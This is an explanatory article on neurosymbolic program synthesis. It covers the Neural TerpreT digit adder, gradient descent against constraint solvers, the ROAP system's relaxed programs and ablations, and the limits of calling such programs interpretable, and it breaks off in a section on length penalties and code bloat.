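# Whether programs synthesised with learned neural components are readable, and what penalising their length does

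## What these programs are, and what it takes for one to be interpretable

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a computer program from a specification, which is often a handful of example inputs paired with the outputs the program should give. In Microsoft Excel's Flash Fill, for example, the user fills in a few cells by hand, and the software finds a small text-editing program that reproduces them and runs it on the rest of the column. Such a synthesiser searches only programs written in a *domain-specific language*, a small set of operations suited to one kind of task, such as cutting and joining strings.

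Program synthesis works when the inputs are already symbols, such as numbers, words or lists. It does not work on photographs, because nobody knows how to write a short program over raw pixels that recognises a cat. Neurosymbolic programs are a response to that problem. *Neurosymbolic Programming* (Chaudhuri, Ellis and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, defines a symbolic component as a function that comes with code, or at least with a specification of what it does, and a neural component as a trainable black box with no such specification. A neurosymbolic program contains neural components and joins them to symbolic ones, or joins them to each other by the rules of a programming language.

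Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, use a narrower definition, in which the symbolic component must have a well-defined meaning and be directly involved in learning or inference. A language model that writes its reasoning in English does not qualify unless it also produces something like a query or a program that a machine then runs or checks.

In the most common arrangement, a neural network turns each image into a symbol, which is a value such as a digit or an object's shape, and a program computes with the symbols. Tang and Ellis (2022), in *From Perception to Programs*, call the network a *symbol grounder*. The grounder *g* maps an input *x* to symbols *s* = *g*(*x*), and running the program *z* on *s* gives the predicted output. The system learns both *g* and *z* from pairs of inputs and outputs, without being told the correct *s*. In one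 of their examples, pictures of a cat, a dog and a frog stand for the hidden numbers 3, 5 and 6. The outputs for three orderings of the pictures are 33, 23 and 21, and the system has to learn both the numbers and the formula, which is the first number plus the product of the other two.

### A program that adds handwritten digits

Gaunt, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2017) built an early system of this kind, Neural TerpreT, which they describe in *Differentiable Programs with Neural Libraries*. One of its tasks starts from a two-by-two grid of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of such images. Each training example pairs a grid with the sum of two of its four digits. The images have no labels, so the system has to learn from the sums alone which two cells to add and which digit each image shows.

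The domain-specific language has six instructions. A read head sits over one cell of the grid, and four of the instructions move it north, east, south or west. Each move also returns the number that the neural network assigns to the image in the new cell. A fifth instruction adds the contents of two registers (numbered storage slots), and the sixth, NOOP, does nothing. A program has four lines, and every line stores its result in a register of its own. Here is a solution that Gaunt and colleagues print, with comments added:

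```
R0 = READ          # fixed start: classify the top-left image
R1 = MOVE_EAST     # step right, classify the top-right image
R2 = MOVE_SOUTH    # step down, classify the bottom-right image
R3 = SUM(R0, R1)   # add two stored numbers
R4 = NOOP          # do nothing
return R3
```

Suppose the grid has 3 and 5 in its top row and 2 and 4 below them. If the network classifies every image correctly, R0 holds 3, R1 holds 5, R2 holds 4, and the program returns 8.

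That is the sum of the top row. But the paper's caption presents the listing as a solution for the right-hand column, which sums to 9 and would need `SUM(R1, R2)`. Either the caption or the argument is almost certainly a misprint, because a top-row program gives the right-column answer only when the top-left and bottom-right digits match, which happens in about one grid in ten, and the trained system got 86% of right-column sums correct. The error doesn't affect the paper's results, but it shows how readable code is useful, since anyone who knows what the six instructions do can find it in a minute with a pencil. They would also notice that, as printed, neither the R2 line nor the NOOP affects the answer.

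The code in this model consists of fourteen discrete choices: four instructions, two argument addresses for each, the register to return, and which of two available networks to call. Everything else that training adjusts is inside the network, which appears in the listing only as a side effect of `READ` and `MOVE`. The network passes a 28 by 28 pixel image through two fully connected layers of 256 units each, and a final layer produces ten probabilities, one per digit. It has about 269,000 adjustable numbers.

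Gaunt and colleagues trained the system on a sequence of eight grid tasks, four with digits and four with handwritten arithmetic operators. At the end it got 86 or 87% of the digit sums right, while the best purely neural competitor on each task got between 35 and 60%. Since the addition is exact, nearly all of the remaining error must come from misread digits. An accuracy of 87% on sums of two digits implies about 93% on single digits. Gaunt and colleagues also found that, during training, accuracy on the top-row task closely followed the network's accuracy at classifying digits.

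### The argument for source code

Neural TerpreT extends an earlier language, TerpreT, which handled only discrete data such as integers. In *TERPRET*, Gaunt, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2016) explained why one might want a learning system to produce source code. They were responding to models like the Neural Turing Machine, in which a neural network operates computer-like parts such as an external memory. These models can learn algorithms but never output them. The algorithm is contained in the controlling network's weights, and a person can study it only by watching what it does on particular inputs. Neural TerpreT reverses this arrangement by putting the program in control and having it call a network when it needs one.

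Part of Gaunt and colleagues' argument is that people can inspect, debug and modify source code. In the digit adder, for example, changing two register addresses turns the printed top-row program into a right-column program, without retraining the network. In the purely neural models they used for comparison, the equivalent of those addresses is spread over hidden layers of 128 units, and there is no known place to make the edit.

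Programming languages make it easy to express the algorithms that people want to write, so a learning system that has to answer in code inherits a bias towards such algorithms. Loops are the clearest case. In the hardest task of the 2017 paper, the system has to evaluate a handwritten arithmetic expression from left to right. It trained only on expressions with two digits. Training rarely succeeded, but when it did, it produced a loop that is provably correct for expressions of any length, so its only errors on long expressions come from misread symbols. A recurrent neural network trained on expressions of up to five digits still did worse on long ones. In a version of the task without images, that network had 21.1 million parameters and the program had 32.

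The claim that these programs generalise better is well supported, but it doesn't show that they are readable, because a program can generalise well and still be hard to understand. Both papers' evidence for readability is the program listings themselves, which are a few lines long and use operations with familiar names. In a later survey, *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, Chaudhuri states the claim more carefully, writing that interpreting such a model means reading its code step by step and understanding what the language's primitives mean. Chaudhuri adds that software tools can analyse the code automatically, and that a short program can express computations that a shallow decision tree, the usual choice for a readable model, cannot. But the same survey lists precise evaluation of these interpretability benefits as work still to be done. The 2021 survey adds that the benefit is greatest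 when the learning algorithm favours models that are more symbolic and structurally simpler.

### What the code leaves out

Gaunt and colleagues acknowledge the limit of their own argument in the TerpreT paper. They point out that programming languages were not designed for classifying images, and that there is no reason to expect code to be a helpful bias there. So perception stays in the network, and the 2017 paper describes its network components as uninterpretable.

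Counting bits shows how lopsided the division is. The *description length* of a model is the number of bits needed to write it down. Often the count also includes the bits needed to write down whatever the model fails to explain in the data, so that a model cannot score well by being short and wrong. Specifying one of *N* equally likely options takes log₂ *N* bits. More generally, an option with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so a rule that makes long programs improbable also increases the number of bits needed to specify them. Gaunt and colleagues put the number of distinct programs in their grid model at up to about 10¹², so specifying one takes around 40 bits. The digit network, at the common rate of 32 bits per weight, takes 8.6 million. Storing the weights less precisely would reduce that figure a good deal, but not to anywhere near 40.

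A reader of the digit adder therefore understands a very small share of the model by size. This is a limited problem because the opaque share only maps one image to one of ten digits, which a person can test against labels without understanding how it works. Gaunt and colleagues did so and measured 97.5% accuracy on digits after further training on the arithmetic task. This test isn't possible when there are no labels, or when the system invents symbols that don't correspond to any label.

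### Ways of joining code and networks

The digit adder puts the network first and the program second. Systems with this layout differ in how much of it they learn. Neural TerpreT and Tang and Ellis's system learn the network and the program together. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) describes languages whose networks are already trained, so only the program has to be found. In *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025), a large model that handles both images and text proposes the relevant objects, properties and actions. A search then looks for the program over them that best separates positive from negative example images. In other frameworks, a developer writes the program. Slides from the University of Pennsylvania show digit addition in three of these, each with a program of one or a few lines. The program's readability then depends on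 the developer, and it remains an open question whether the network has learned the right symbols.

Chaudhuri and colleagues describe several other layouts, and what a reader can learn from the code differs in each. In one, synthesised code processes the raw input and a network then makes the final decision. A person can read the code to learn what information the network receives, but not how the network decides.

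A program and a network can also run side by side and have their outputs added, as in *h*(*x*) = *e*(*x*) + *f*(*x*), where *e* is the program and *f* the network. Researchers have used this for controllers, with the network correcting the program's output. Reading *e* gives a decent picture of the behaviour if *f* is usually small, but *e* may be close to irrelevant if *f* is large. A reader can't tell how large *f* is from the program's code alone.

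The remaining common layout is a branch, which uses the program's answer if some condition holds and the network's otherwise. Safety researchers favour it. A synthesised program computes which actions are safe in the current state, accepts the network's proposed action if it is one of them, and substitutes a safe action if it is not. Chaudhuri describes verifying programs with a neural branch by replacing the network with an arbitrary choice and proving that the program is safe whatever that choice is. The proof then covers the real network too, however opaque it is. Someone reading the code can therefore establish that the system is safe, but not why it acts as it does, since the network may be making every interesting decision within the safe set.

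### Three tests

"Interpretable" refers to three properties in this literature, and a program can have some without the others. *Readability* means that people who read the code can predict what it will output, explain it, or correct it. *Symbol correctness* means that the values passed from the network to the program mean what a reader takes them to mean. *Faithfulness* means that the code on the page matches the computation the model performs.

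A two-line program is enough to separate them. It takes two images of digits and returns the gap between them:

```
d = READ(left) - READ(right)
return abs(d)
```

Given a 7 and a 3, the program returns 4. Suppose first that the network has learned to read every digit *n* as 9 − *n*. The 7 becomes a 2, the 3 becomes a 6, and the program still returns 4. It returns the right answer for every other pair of digits too. The code is easy to read and is exactly what the model runs, but the symbols are wrong, and checking outputs on this task will not reveal the error. It appears only when somebody uses the same network for another purpose, such as adding the digits. Researchers call a solution like this a *reasoning shortcut*.

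Tang and Ellis score their system in three ways, one of which would expose the backwards reader. The first score checks whether the synthesised program gives the right outputs when run on the true symbols. The second measures the squared error between the network's symbols and the true ones, and the third measures the error of the whole model from image to output. The backwards reader would get perfect program and whole-model scores, but its symbol error would average 33, where the maximum for a single digit is 81. Tang and Ellis could compute the symbol error because they built the task and withheld the true symbols from training. Someone who applies the method to data without known symbols cannot compute it.

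Now give the network correct symbols, and let the code be this:

```
p = F17(left, right)
return F4(p)
```

F17 and F4 are routines that the system has learned and stored in a library. The program computes the same gap and the model runs it as printed, but a person who sees only these lines cannot tell what it does. It is at least as short as the original. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) presents a more radical form of the problem, because its system learns the language as well as the programs. The operations are discrete and come in sequence, as in ordinary code, but no person assigned them meanings. Chaudhuri describes interpretation as reading a program step by step with knowledge of its primitives, so someone must work out what the primitives do before anyone can read these programs that way.

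Familiar primitives don't guarantee that a program is readable either. Chaudhuri's survey includes a program that decides from tracking data whether two laboratory mice are engaged in a "sniff". The program is a single conditional with nine numerical constants, and its accuracy is 0.87, against 0.89 for a recurrent neural network. In the survey's paraphrase, it is a sniff if the mice are close together, and otherwise it is a sniff if their accelerations differ little. The constants give a slightly different rule, assuming that a positive value means "yes" and that the conditional works like an ordinary one. The program uses the acceleration rule only when the distance between the mice is above about 12.8. At shorter distances it answers "yes" below about 8.5 and "no" otherwise. The paraphrase omits this "no" case, although a specialist wrote it and the program is only one line long. Whether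 ordinary users do better or worse with longer code has to be tested with people, because it can't be judged from how the code looks.

Faithfulness can fail even when the symbols are good and the code is clear. To train programs by gradient descent, designers commonly replace each discrete choice with weights between 0 and 1, so during training a line may be partly one operation and partly another. Suppose training on the gap program stops with a weight of 0.8 on subtraction and 0.2 on addition. Whoever prints the code will naturally show the operation with the larger weight, which gives the two clean lines at the top. But in Tang and Ellis's scheme, the model computes a weighted sum of the operations' results. For 7 and 3 that is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10, or 5.2, while the printed program gives 4. The printed program is close to the model, but a reader can't tell from it how close.

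In the TerpreT paper, Gaunt and colleagues say that a learned model can be expressed as interpretable source code "when appropriately discretized". This applies to the end product of training, not to every state the model passes through. They also report that several of their training runs stalled at weights that did not correspond to any discrete program, so those models could not be faithfully written out as source code.

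## Training the network and the program together

Those stalled runs are a side effect of how most of these systems search for a program. They search that way because learning the network and finding the program each depend on the other. If the system already had the right program, it could routinely train the network by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to a model's adjustable numbers to reduce the error. The network would then move towards symbols that the program turns into the right outputs. Finding the program would be ordinary program synthesis if the network were already trained, because its symbols could serve as inputs. At the start of training the system has neither. An untrained network produces noise, which no short program can turn into the right outputs, and a wrong program pushes the network towards wrong symbols.

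The simplest solution is to supply either a trained network or a hand-written program in advance. A programmer can also supply only part of the program. In *Programming with a Differentiable Forth Interpreter* (Bošnjak, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2016), the programmer writes a sketch in Forth, a small stack-based language. The sketch might specify how to move through a list but leave empty slots for what to do at each step. Gradient descent then fills the slots using input-output examples. The system learned to sort and add this way.

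Tang and Ellis describe three approaches that researchers have tried when both the network and the program must be learned. One is to restrict the network's weights to a few discrete values and give the whole problem to a SAT solver, a tool that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. Another is to alternate between improving the network with the program fixed and improving the program with the network fixed. The most popular is to make the program continuous, so that gradient descent can train both together. Tang and Ellis chose this approach because they conjectured that it would work best in the near future, since it can use the methods and software of deep learning.

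In Neural TerpreT, Gaunt and colleagues allowed at most one new untrained network per task. If a program could choose between two untrained networks, the pair would behave like one large network that could not be split afterwards into a digit reader and an operator reader. Joint training also needs enough data. Training on a single digit-adding task with 1,000 example grids gave an accuracy of only about 40%. With 4,000 or more, both the system and its purely neural competitors could learn each task separately.

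### Relaxing the program

Gradient descent trains a network by changing its weights in small steps, such as 0.01, to reduce the error. It can't change addition into multiplication this way because there are no instructions in between. *Relaxation* solves this by giving each possible instruction a fractional weight that gradient descent can adjust, like the 0.8 and 0.2 in the earlier subtraction example.

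Tang and Ellis's system is called ROAP, for "Regularize, Overparameterize, Amortize, for Programs". Each line of a ROAP program applies one operation to the results of two earlier lines. There are four operations: addition, subtraction, multiplication, and a no-op that copies its left argument. The *V* symbols from the network fill lines 1 to *V*, and the program proper starts on the line after. Line *l* then has the value:

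```
Exec(l) = s_l                                     if l ≤ V
Exec(l) = sum over o of  zO[l,o] × F_o(A, B)      if l > V

     A  = sum over a < l of  zL[l,a] × Exec(a)
     B  = sum over b < l of  zR[l,b] × Exec(b)
```

Here `F_o` is operation number *o*, and `zO[l,o]` is its weight on line *l*. The tables `zL` and `zR` hold the weights of the earlier lines as left and right arguments. In an ordinary program, each choice has one weight of 1 and the rest are 0, so the sums reduce to a single operation and two arguments. In a relaxed program, the weights for a choice can be any fractions that add up to 1. The output is the value of the last line.

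Suppose a program has a single line whose arguments are settled, with the symbol 3 on the left and the symbol 5 on the right. Its operation is still undecided, with a weight of 0.5 on addition and 0.5 on multiplication. The line computes 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 15 = 11.5, which neither the addition program (8) nor the multiplication program (15) would give.

The blend is useful because it can improve gradually. If the right output is 15, the blend's output of 11.5 has a squared error of 12.25. Moving 0.01 of weight from addition to multiplication raises the output to 11.57 and cuts the squared error to about 11.76, so gradient descent keeps moving weight to multiplication. A *differentiable interpreter* is a procedure that runs relaxed programs like this one and lets gradients flow back through them.

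Training also uses the same error to adjust the network. Raising the first symbol from 3 to 3.01 raises the output by 0.03, so training will push that symbol up at the same time. On this one example, the system could reach an output of exactly 15 by leaving the operation half undecided and reading the first image as 4.17, which would make both the program and the network wrong. This compromise will usually produce errors on other examples, but the formula doesn't rule it out.

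If the next line squares the result, the relaxed program gives 11.5², which is 132.25, while the two discrete programs give 64 and 225, which average 144.5. So a relaxed program does not compute the average of the outputs of the programs it mixes, and its error can be a poor guide to how good any of those programs is.

TerpreT, the 2016 language that handled only discrete data, would store the undecided result as "8 with probability 0.5, 15 with probability 0.5" instead of averaging the two numbers. This works for values that have no sensible average, such as memory addresses, but it requires every variable to have a limited range. TerpreT also treats the inputs to each operation as independent, which they often aren't. If two registers hold copies of the same undecided value, their difference must be 0, but TerpreT gives some probability to other answers.

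### Why gradient descent stalls

To find out how badly the search can go wrong, Gaunt and colleagues designed a puzzle called the parity chain. It has *K* switches in a ring, each set to 0 or 1. The first is fixed at 0, and the examples require every pair of neighbours to match. The only solution is to set them all to 0, which is easy to see by going round the ring.

Gradient descent gives each unknown switch a weight μ, the probability that it is 1. Suppose that, early in training, a switch's left neighbour settles at 0 and its right neighbour at 1. The switch matches its left neighbour with probability 1 − μ and its right neighbour with probability μ. The training objective rewards matching both, so training maximises μ(1 − μ), and the switch stays at the maximum, μ = 0.5. Its neighbours don't move either, because the function that turns adjustable scores into probabilities is flat near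 0 and 1. The run ends with a block of 1s that has a switch stuck at 0.5 at each end, and only flipping the whole block at once would help.

Gaunt and colleagues proved that there are at least 2^((*K*−1)/2) of these dead ends, which is about 10¹⁹ for 128 switches. Training does run into them, and the table gives the share of runs that found the solution. The tuned runs used 100 random settings of the training method, with ten runs each, and included techniques such as adding noise to the gradients.

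| Number of switches | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 100% | 53% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tuned, average of all settings | 84% | 42% | 21% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Tuned, best setting | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 80% | 0% |

The bottom row makes the results look better than they typically were, because it shows only the best of 100 settings at each length. Gaunt and colleagues call the 80% at 64 switches an anomaly, because the random starting point made hardly any difference under that setting. At 128 switches, no run succeeded under any setting.

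Gradients can also fade before they reach the early steps of a program. Of the sixteen possible logic gates with two inputs, exactly eight output 1 for any given pair of inputs. A relaxed gate with equal weight on all sixteen therefore outputs 0.5 whatever it receives, so no gradient passes through it to earlier gates. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) measured this fading in networks built from relaxed gates. With the original way of setting up the weights, the gradient fell below the precision of the computer's arithmetic after 16 layers, and after 40 it was around 10⁻³⁴. A different parametrisation of the gates helped a great deal, as did starting each gate close to one that passes an input straight through. The failure of gradient descent on circuits in 2016 was therefore partly due to technique, and later work has fixed some of it.

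The programming language also matters, because some languages spread uncertainty further than others. *Differentiable Functional Program Interpreters* (Feser, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with a pointer to the next free memory cell. Two successive instructions each have a 50% chance of storing a number and moving the pointer to the next cell. If the pointer starts at cell 1, it ends at cell 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. The contents of cell 1 also become uncertain, since either instruction may have written to it, and the uncertainty grows as programs get longer.

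Feser and colleagues reduced the blurring by borrowing from functional programming. They fixed where each instruction stores its result, kept different types of data apart, and replaced jumps between lines with ready-made loops over lists. They then tried to learn three list programs, one to find the length, one to reverse the list and one to sum it, with 300 runs for each. No runs succeeded in the assembly-style language with jumps. In the full functional language, 100% of runs succeeded for length, 48% for reversal and 92% for summing. But when they allowed somewhat longer programs, which increased the number of possible programs from about 10⁷ to 10²⁰, the success rate fell to 18% for reversal and 38% for summing.

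### Gradient descent against constraint solvers

A constraint solver treats the unknown instructions as variables and the examples as conditions they must satisfy. When a partial choice contradicts an example, the solver can discard every program that contains that choice. This is trivial on the parity chain, because the first switch is 0, so the second must be 0, and so on round the ring.

The TerpreT language was built to compare gradient descent with traditional search methods. From one description of a task, it can produce versions for gradient descent, an integer linear programming solver, the logic solver Z3, and Sketch, a program synthesiser that fills holes in partial programs. Gaunt and colleagues believed they were the first to compare the two kinds of search in this way. They set twelve tasks, three each for Turing machines, Boolean circuits, an assembly language, and a language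 made of small blocks with jumps between them.

Sketch solved all twelve problems. Z3 and the linear programming solver each solved eight within the four-hour limit, and gradient descent solved six. On the full adder, a circuit that adds two bits and a carry, Gaunt and colleagues ran gradient descent 2,400 times and it never succeeded. When they let training run five times as long, 3 of 2,400 runs succeeded. Z3 solved the same problem in 1.9 seconds and Sketch in 3.5.

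If anything, the comparison favoured gradient descent, which got thousands of attempts and a search for good settings, while each solver got one run with no tuning. Feser and colleagues found a similar result when they compared gradient descent with λ², a discrete synthesiser for list programs. λ² solved ten of their thirteen tasks, in milliseconds. On the three it failed, some version of the gradient method found a solution at least once, though on two of them the success rate was 1% or less.

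All these tasks had exact, discrete inputs, and TerpreT's had at most sixteen examples each. Solvers are strongest on such tasks. They are much harder to use when the inputs are photographs and the network is untrained, because every symbol depends on thousands or millions of unknown weights, and some symbols will be wrong even after training. A single misread digit is enough to make a solver reject the right program, whereas in gradient descent it only makes the error slightly larger. Feser and colleagues concluded that the future of differentiable languages lay in problems like these, such as those with perceptual data, rather than in competing with solvers on clean lists.

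### Why spare lines help

Gaunt and colleagues also found that allowing a bigger program than the task needs, known as *overparameterisation*, makes gradient descent more successful but usually makes solvers slower. They tested it first on a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only if both its inputs are 1. The smallest solution within their set of gates uses two gates and two wires. With exactly those resources, gradient descent found it from 36% of 100 random starting points. With a third gate and a third wire, the success rate was 60%.

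They repeated the experiment on the full adder, which needs at least five gates and four wires. A larger share of attempts succeeded as they added gates and wires beyond that minimum. The expected time to a solution, counting failed attempts, did not clearly rise, whereas Sketch generally took longer as the circuit grew.

Their explanation comes from research on neural networks. Training can get stuck at a local minimum, where every small change to the parameters makes the result worse. With more parameters, it is less likely that every change is bad, so training tends to meet plateaus, where some change still helps, instead of local minima. The minimal NAND problem has 14 free parameters and the enlarged one has 30. Gaunt and colleagues saw training on the enlarged problem pause on plateaus and then continue improving, which is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it.

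Spare lines also increase the number of solutions. Suppose a task in ROAP's language has three symbols and the target is the first plus the second. With one line, four operations and three choices for each argument give 36 possible programs, and 2 of them compute the target. With two lines, 92 of the 2,304 possible programs do. Some do the addition on the last line and ignore the line before, while others add first and then copy the result. There are 46 times as many solutions with two lines as with one, but their share of all programs falls from 5.6% to 4.0%.

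A method that must rule out wrong programs now has 64 times as many to eliminate, and a slightly smaller share of the programs are correct. Gradient descent, which doesn't check programs one by one, only needs to reach a correct one from its starting point, and 92 scattered solutions are probably easier to reach than 2. But the solution it reaches may be full of useless lines, so ROAP also penalises length.

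### How ROAP was tested

Tang and Ellis tested these ideas on images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, frogs and ships. Each class stands for a number from 1 to 10. Each input is three photographs, and the output is the result of applying an arithmetic formula to their three hidden numbers. Each of the 500 tasks has its own formula of up to three operators, such as (*s*₁ + *s*₃) × (*s*₁ − *s*₃). All the tasks share one symbol grounder, an 18-layer convolutional network.

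ROAP searches over programs of 30 lines, although three lines are enough for any of the formulas. A program that long can multiply a number by itself many times, and early runs crashed when values overflowed. Tang and Ellis therefore divided the hidden numbers by ten, giving a range of 0.1 to 1.0.

A second neural network, the program predictor, takes a set of symbols and outputs from one task and produces the weights for that task's program, so the weights of the 500 programs are not separate adjustable numbers. In this approach, called *amortised inference*, the system learns to search once for all the tasks, and what the predictor learns from easy formulas can help it with harder ones. A method called Gumbel-softmax also adds random noise, so that each training step tries a slightly different sample of program choices and the search explores more.

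This is a lot of supervision, even though no image has a label. Each task has a million training examples, so the system receives 500 million outputs, while labelling CIFAR-10's training images directly would take 50,000 labels. Some tasks also use formulas with no operators, such as *s*₁, so their output is the hidden number of one of the pictures. These tasks aren't marked for the system, but once the predictor finds the right program for one of them, the network in effect has labelled data.

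### What each part contributes

The full system recovered 459 of the 500 programs, judged on the true symbols. Tang and Ellis then removed or changed one part of the system at a time and retrained it. Errors in the table below are mean squared errors, and the last column comes from a separate test on larger numbers.

| Version | Programs recovered | Symbol error | Output error | Output error, larger numbers |
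|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, 30 lines | 459 | 0.00086 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 10 lines | 58 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 2.12 |
| 3 lines | 56 | 1.10 | 0.16 | 2.08 |
| Fixed tree in place of free lines | 345 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| No shared program predictor | 136 | 0.059 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| No random noise | 8 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 4.40 |
| Neural network in place of programs | 0 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 1.03 |

Ten lines is more than three times what any formula needs, yet a 10-line sketch did hardly better than a three-line one. In a breakdown by sketch size, the improvement comes between 10 and 20 lines. The system recovered 87% of the longest formulas with 20 lines but only 74% with 30, so adding lines does not always help. The 74% is hard to reconcile with 459 out of 500, since most formulas with up to three operators have exactly three, so the breakdown probably comes from a different run. Anyone building such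 a system will probably need to try several sizes, because it needs many more spare lines than the NAND experiment would suggest.

The fixed-tree version also supports this idea. It arranges the operations in a tree, where each operation always takes its arguments from the two branches below it. It can express the same formulas, but in fewer ways, and it recovered 345.

Without the shared predictor, each task's program has its own free weights, and the number of programs recovered drops to 136. The symbols also get worse. An error of 0.059 corresponds to a typical mistake of about 0.24, more than two steps on the scale from 0.1 to 1.0. In the full system the typical mistake is about 0.03, well under one step. Tang and Ellis describe a feedback loop in which correct programs improve the symbols and better symbols make the remaining programs easier to find.

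The noise matters more than any other change to the training method. Noise from random sampling was also crucial in a very different system, described in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, which learns its own programming language. Removing the noise from the part that runs the programs cut accuracy on unfamiliar tasks from 97% to 5%. Removing it from the part that makes the first guess at a program cut accuracy to 76%.

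For anyone who wants to trust the code, the most important comparison is with the bottom row, where a neural network computes the outputs from the symbols and there are no programs. This version has the same output error as the full system, 0.11, but its symbol error is 0.95. A network that ignored the pictures and always answered 0.55 would have a symbol error of 0.0825. So a model can be as accurate as ROAP on the test images while the values in its middle layer are nothing like the hidden numbers. Part of the symbol error arises because the second network can undo any change of scale, so the first doesn't need to use the scale from 0.1 to 1.0. The first network may well be separating the ten classes perfectly, but someone who read its values as numbers would still be badly misled. Low output error can also hide wrong programs. The 10-line version has an output error of only 0.14, but nearly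 nine in ten of its programs are wrong.

The last column shows how well the arithmetic carries over to larger numbers. Tang and Ellis gave the system examples of a new task with hidden numbers of up to 0.5, then tested it on numbers from 0.6 to 1.0. The full system's error was 0.07, against 1.03 for the purely neural version. This is good evidence that a correct program works beyond its training range, as expected of a formula, but not that the system can handle unfamiliar images, since the network had already seen the pictures for the larger numbers in earlier tasks. With the network already trained, Tang and Ellis found the new task's program by enumerative search instead of gradient descent. Enumerative search builds programs from small pieces and tests them one after another.

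### How often training works

Each result in the table is the best of about three runs, chosen by output error on the training data. This selection matters because most runs fail. When Tang and Ellis repeated the experiment more than ten times, with newly drawn formulas each time, a third of the runs learned the symbols. With a single task instead of 500, 10.5% did.

Even that third depends on a lenient standard. A run counts as successful if its symbol error is at most 0.05, which is only about 40% below the error from always answering 0.55. The best single-task run had an error of 0.039, so its typical mistake was about two steps on the scale. The best run with 500 tasks had an error of only 0.00086. The benefit of many tasks therefore shows more clearly in the symbol error of the best runs than in the two success rates, which may come from as few as a dozen runs each.

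The failure rate also weakens the comparisons between versions. If each run has a one-in-three chance of success, all three runs of a version will fail about 30% of the time, so a version that scores badly in the table may have been unlucky. The chance that the 10-line and 3-line versions would both fail through bad luck alone is about 9%. Chance is unlikely to explain why all the changes looked harmful, and Gaunt and colleagues also found that extra resources helped on circuits. But the exact size of any one difference is weak evidence.

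If one run in three succeeds, a user needs about six runs for a 90% chance of at least one success, compared with 21 runs if the success rate is 10.5%. It is harder to tell which run succeeded, because wrong programs and wrong symbols can produce an output error close to that of the right ones.

In the slides *Non-Canonical Tasks in Synthesis and Learning*, Ellis (2023) states that ordinary gradient descent doesn't work on these problems without extra tricks, and lists the ones needed as multitask training, overparameterisation and a special penalty on program length. Multitask training is also meant to stop the network from computing the whole answer itself, which would leave the program with nothing to do.

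### Which kind of search to use

Tang and Ellis did not compare ROAP with a solver or with an alternating method on the same image tasks. They say the main open question is whether pure gradient search is better than either. Their results show that joint training by gradient descent can work, but not that it is the best method.

More recent work has made gradient search look stronger on symbolic tasks than it did in 2016. The system in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* is first trained on many tasks. For a new task, a network guesses a program, and gradient descent then adjusts the guess until it fits the examples. In one test, the system was trained to shift lists by one to five places and tested on shifts of six to ten. Accuracy was 0% with the first guess alone, 10% when other programs were sampled from the same network, and 99% with gradient search.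 On DeepCoder, a benchmark of short list-processing programs, the system was competitive with ExeDec, a synthesiser trained on the true programs, even though the system itself was trained only on inputs and outputs.

That doesn't overturn TerpreT's finding. The 2016 experiments started from random weights in a human-designed language, with at most sixteen examples. The newer system trained on 11.6 million tasks for DeepCoder alone, and it learned a language that suits gradient descent. None of its tasks involved images. Its results do suggest that gradient search depends heavily on a good starting point, and ROAP's program predictor serves much the same purpose.

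Work with images has usually avoided the circular problem by starting from pre-trained networks, as in *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*. Large general-purpose models make this easier still, because a user can prompt one for the symbols. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) compares such prompting with training a network through a program written by an expert. Some of the trained networks gave right answers without learning a distinction the program relied on, such as whether an object was small or large. An expert-written program therefore removes half of the search but doesn't guarantee sensible symbols.

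Joint training needs a lot of data and some runs fail, so there is little reason to use it when a pre-trained model can already supply the symbols. Such a model could supply ROAP's digit-like symbols, since CIFAR-10 has labels and any modern image model can tell a cat from a frog. Joint training makes more sense where nobody can list the symbols beforehand. Tang and Ellis give this as their motive, arguing that the right symbols vary between domains and that engineers may fail to anticipate them. They later applied the method to reconstructing three-dimensional objects, and Ellis's slides show a program assembling shapes from a library of neural parts. Those parts have no standard names or labels, so a pre-trained classifier could not simply have supplied them.

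## Penalising program length during training

Many of the spare lines that help ROAP find its formulas stay in the program after the search succeeds, even though their work cancels out or changes nothing. Researchers in genetic programming, an older method that makes new programs by recombining and altering existing ones, met the same problem long ago. They call it *code bloat*, meaning that programs keep growing after they have stopped improving. ROAP counters it with a *length penalty*, a term in the training objective that grows with the length of the program.

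### Why spare lines end up in the code

Some spare lines are harmless. ROAP's output is the value of the last line, so a line that the last line never uses, directly or through other lines, has no effect. A simple tool can trace back from the output and delete everything it doesn't reach. The troublesome lines are the ones it does reach. Here is a program for *s*₁ + *s*₂:

```
t1 = s1 + s2
t2 = t1 + s3
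t3 = t2 - s3
return t3
```

Every line is used to compute the output, but the last two cancel each other out. Both kinds of spare line are *dead code*, meaning code that can be removed without changing the output, but lines that cancel out are harder to spot.

Programs like this are easy to find because there are so many of them. In a 30-line ROAP program with three symbols, each of the last line's two arguments can be any of 32 earlier lines, only three of which hold the symbols themselves. If the arguments were chosen at random, both would be symbols less than 1% of the time. So a random program nearly always uses intermediate lines, and a random program that happens to be correct usually does too.

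A forum discussion, *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?*, contains a more general version of this counting argument. A 1,000-bit program can be padded with code that never runs to make nearly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of 2,000 bits that give the same output. A function that needs 1,900 bits leaves much less room for padding, so it has far fewer 2,000-bit versions. A search that allows programs to be longer than necessary is therefore more likely to find simple behaviour, but the code that produces it will probably be long.

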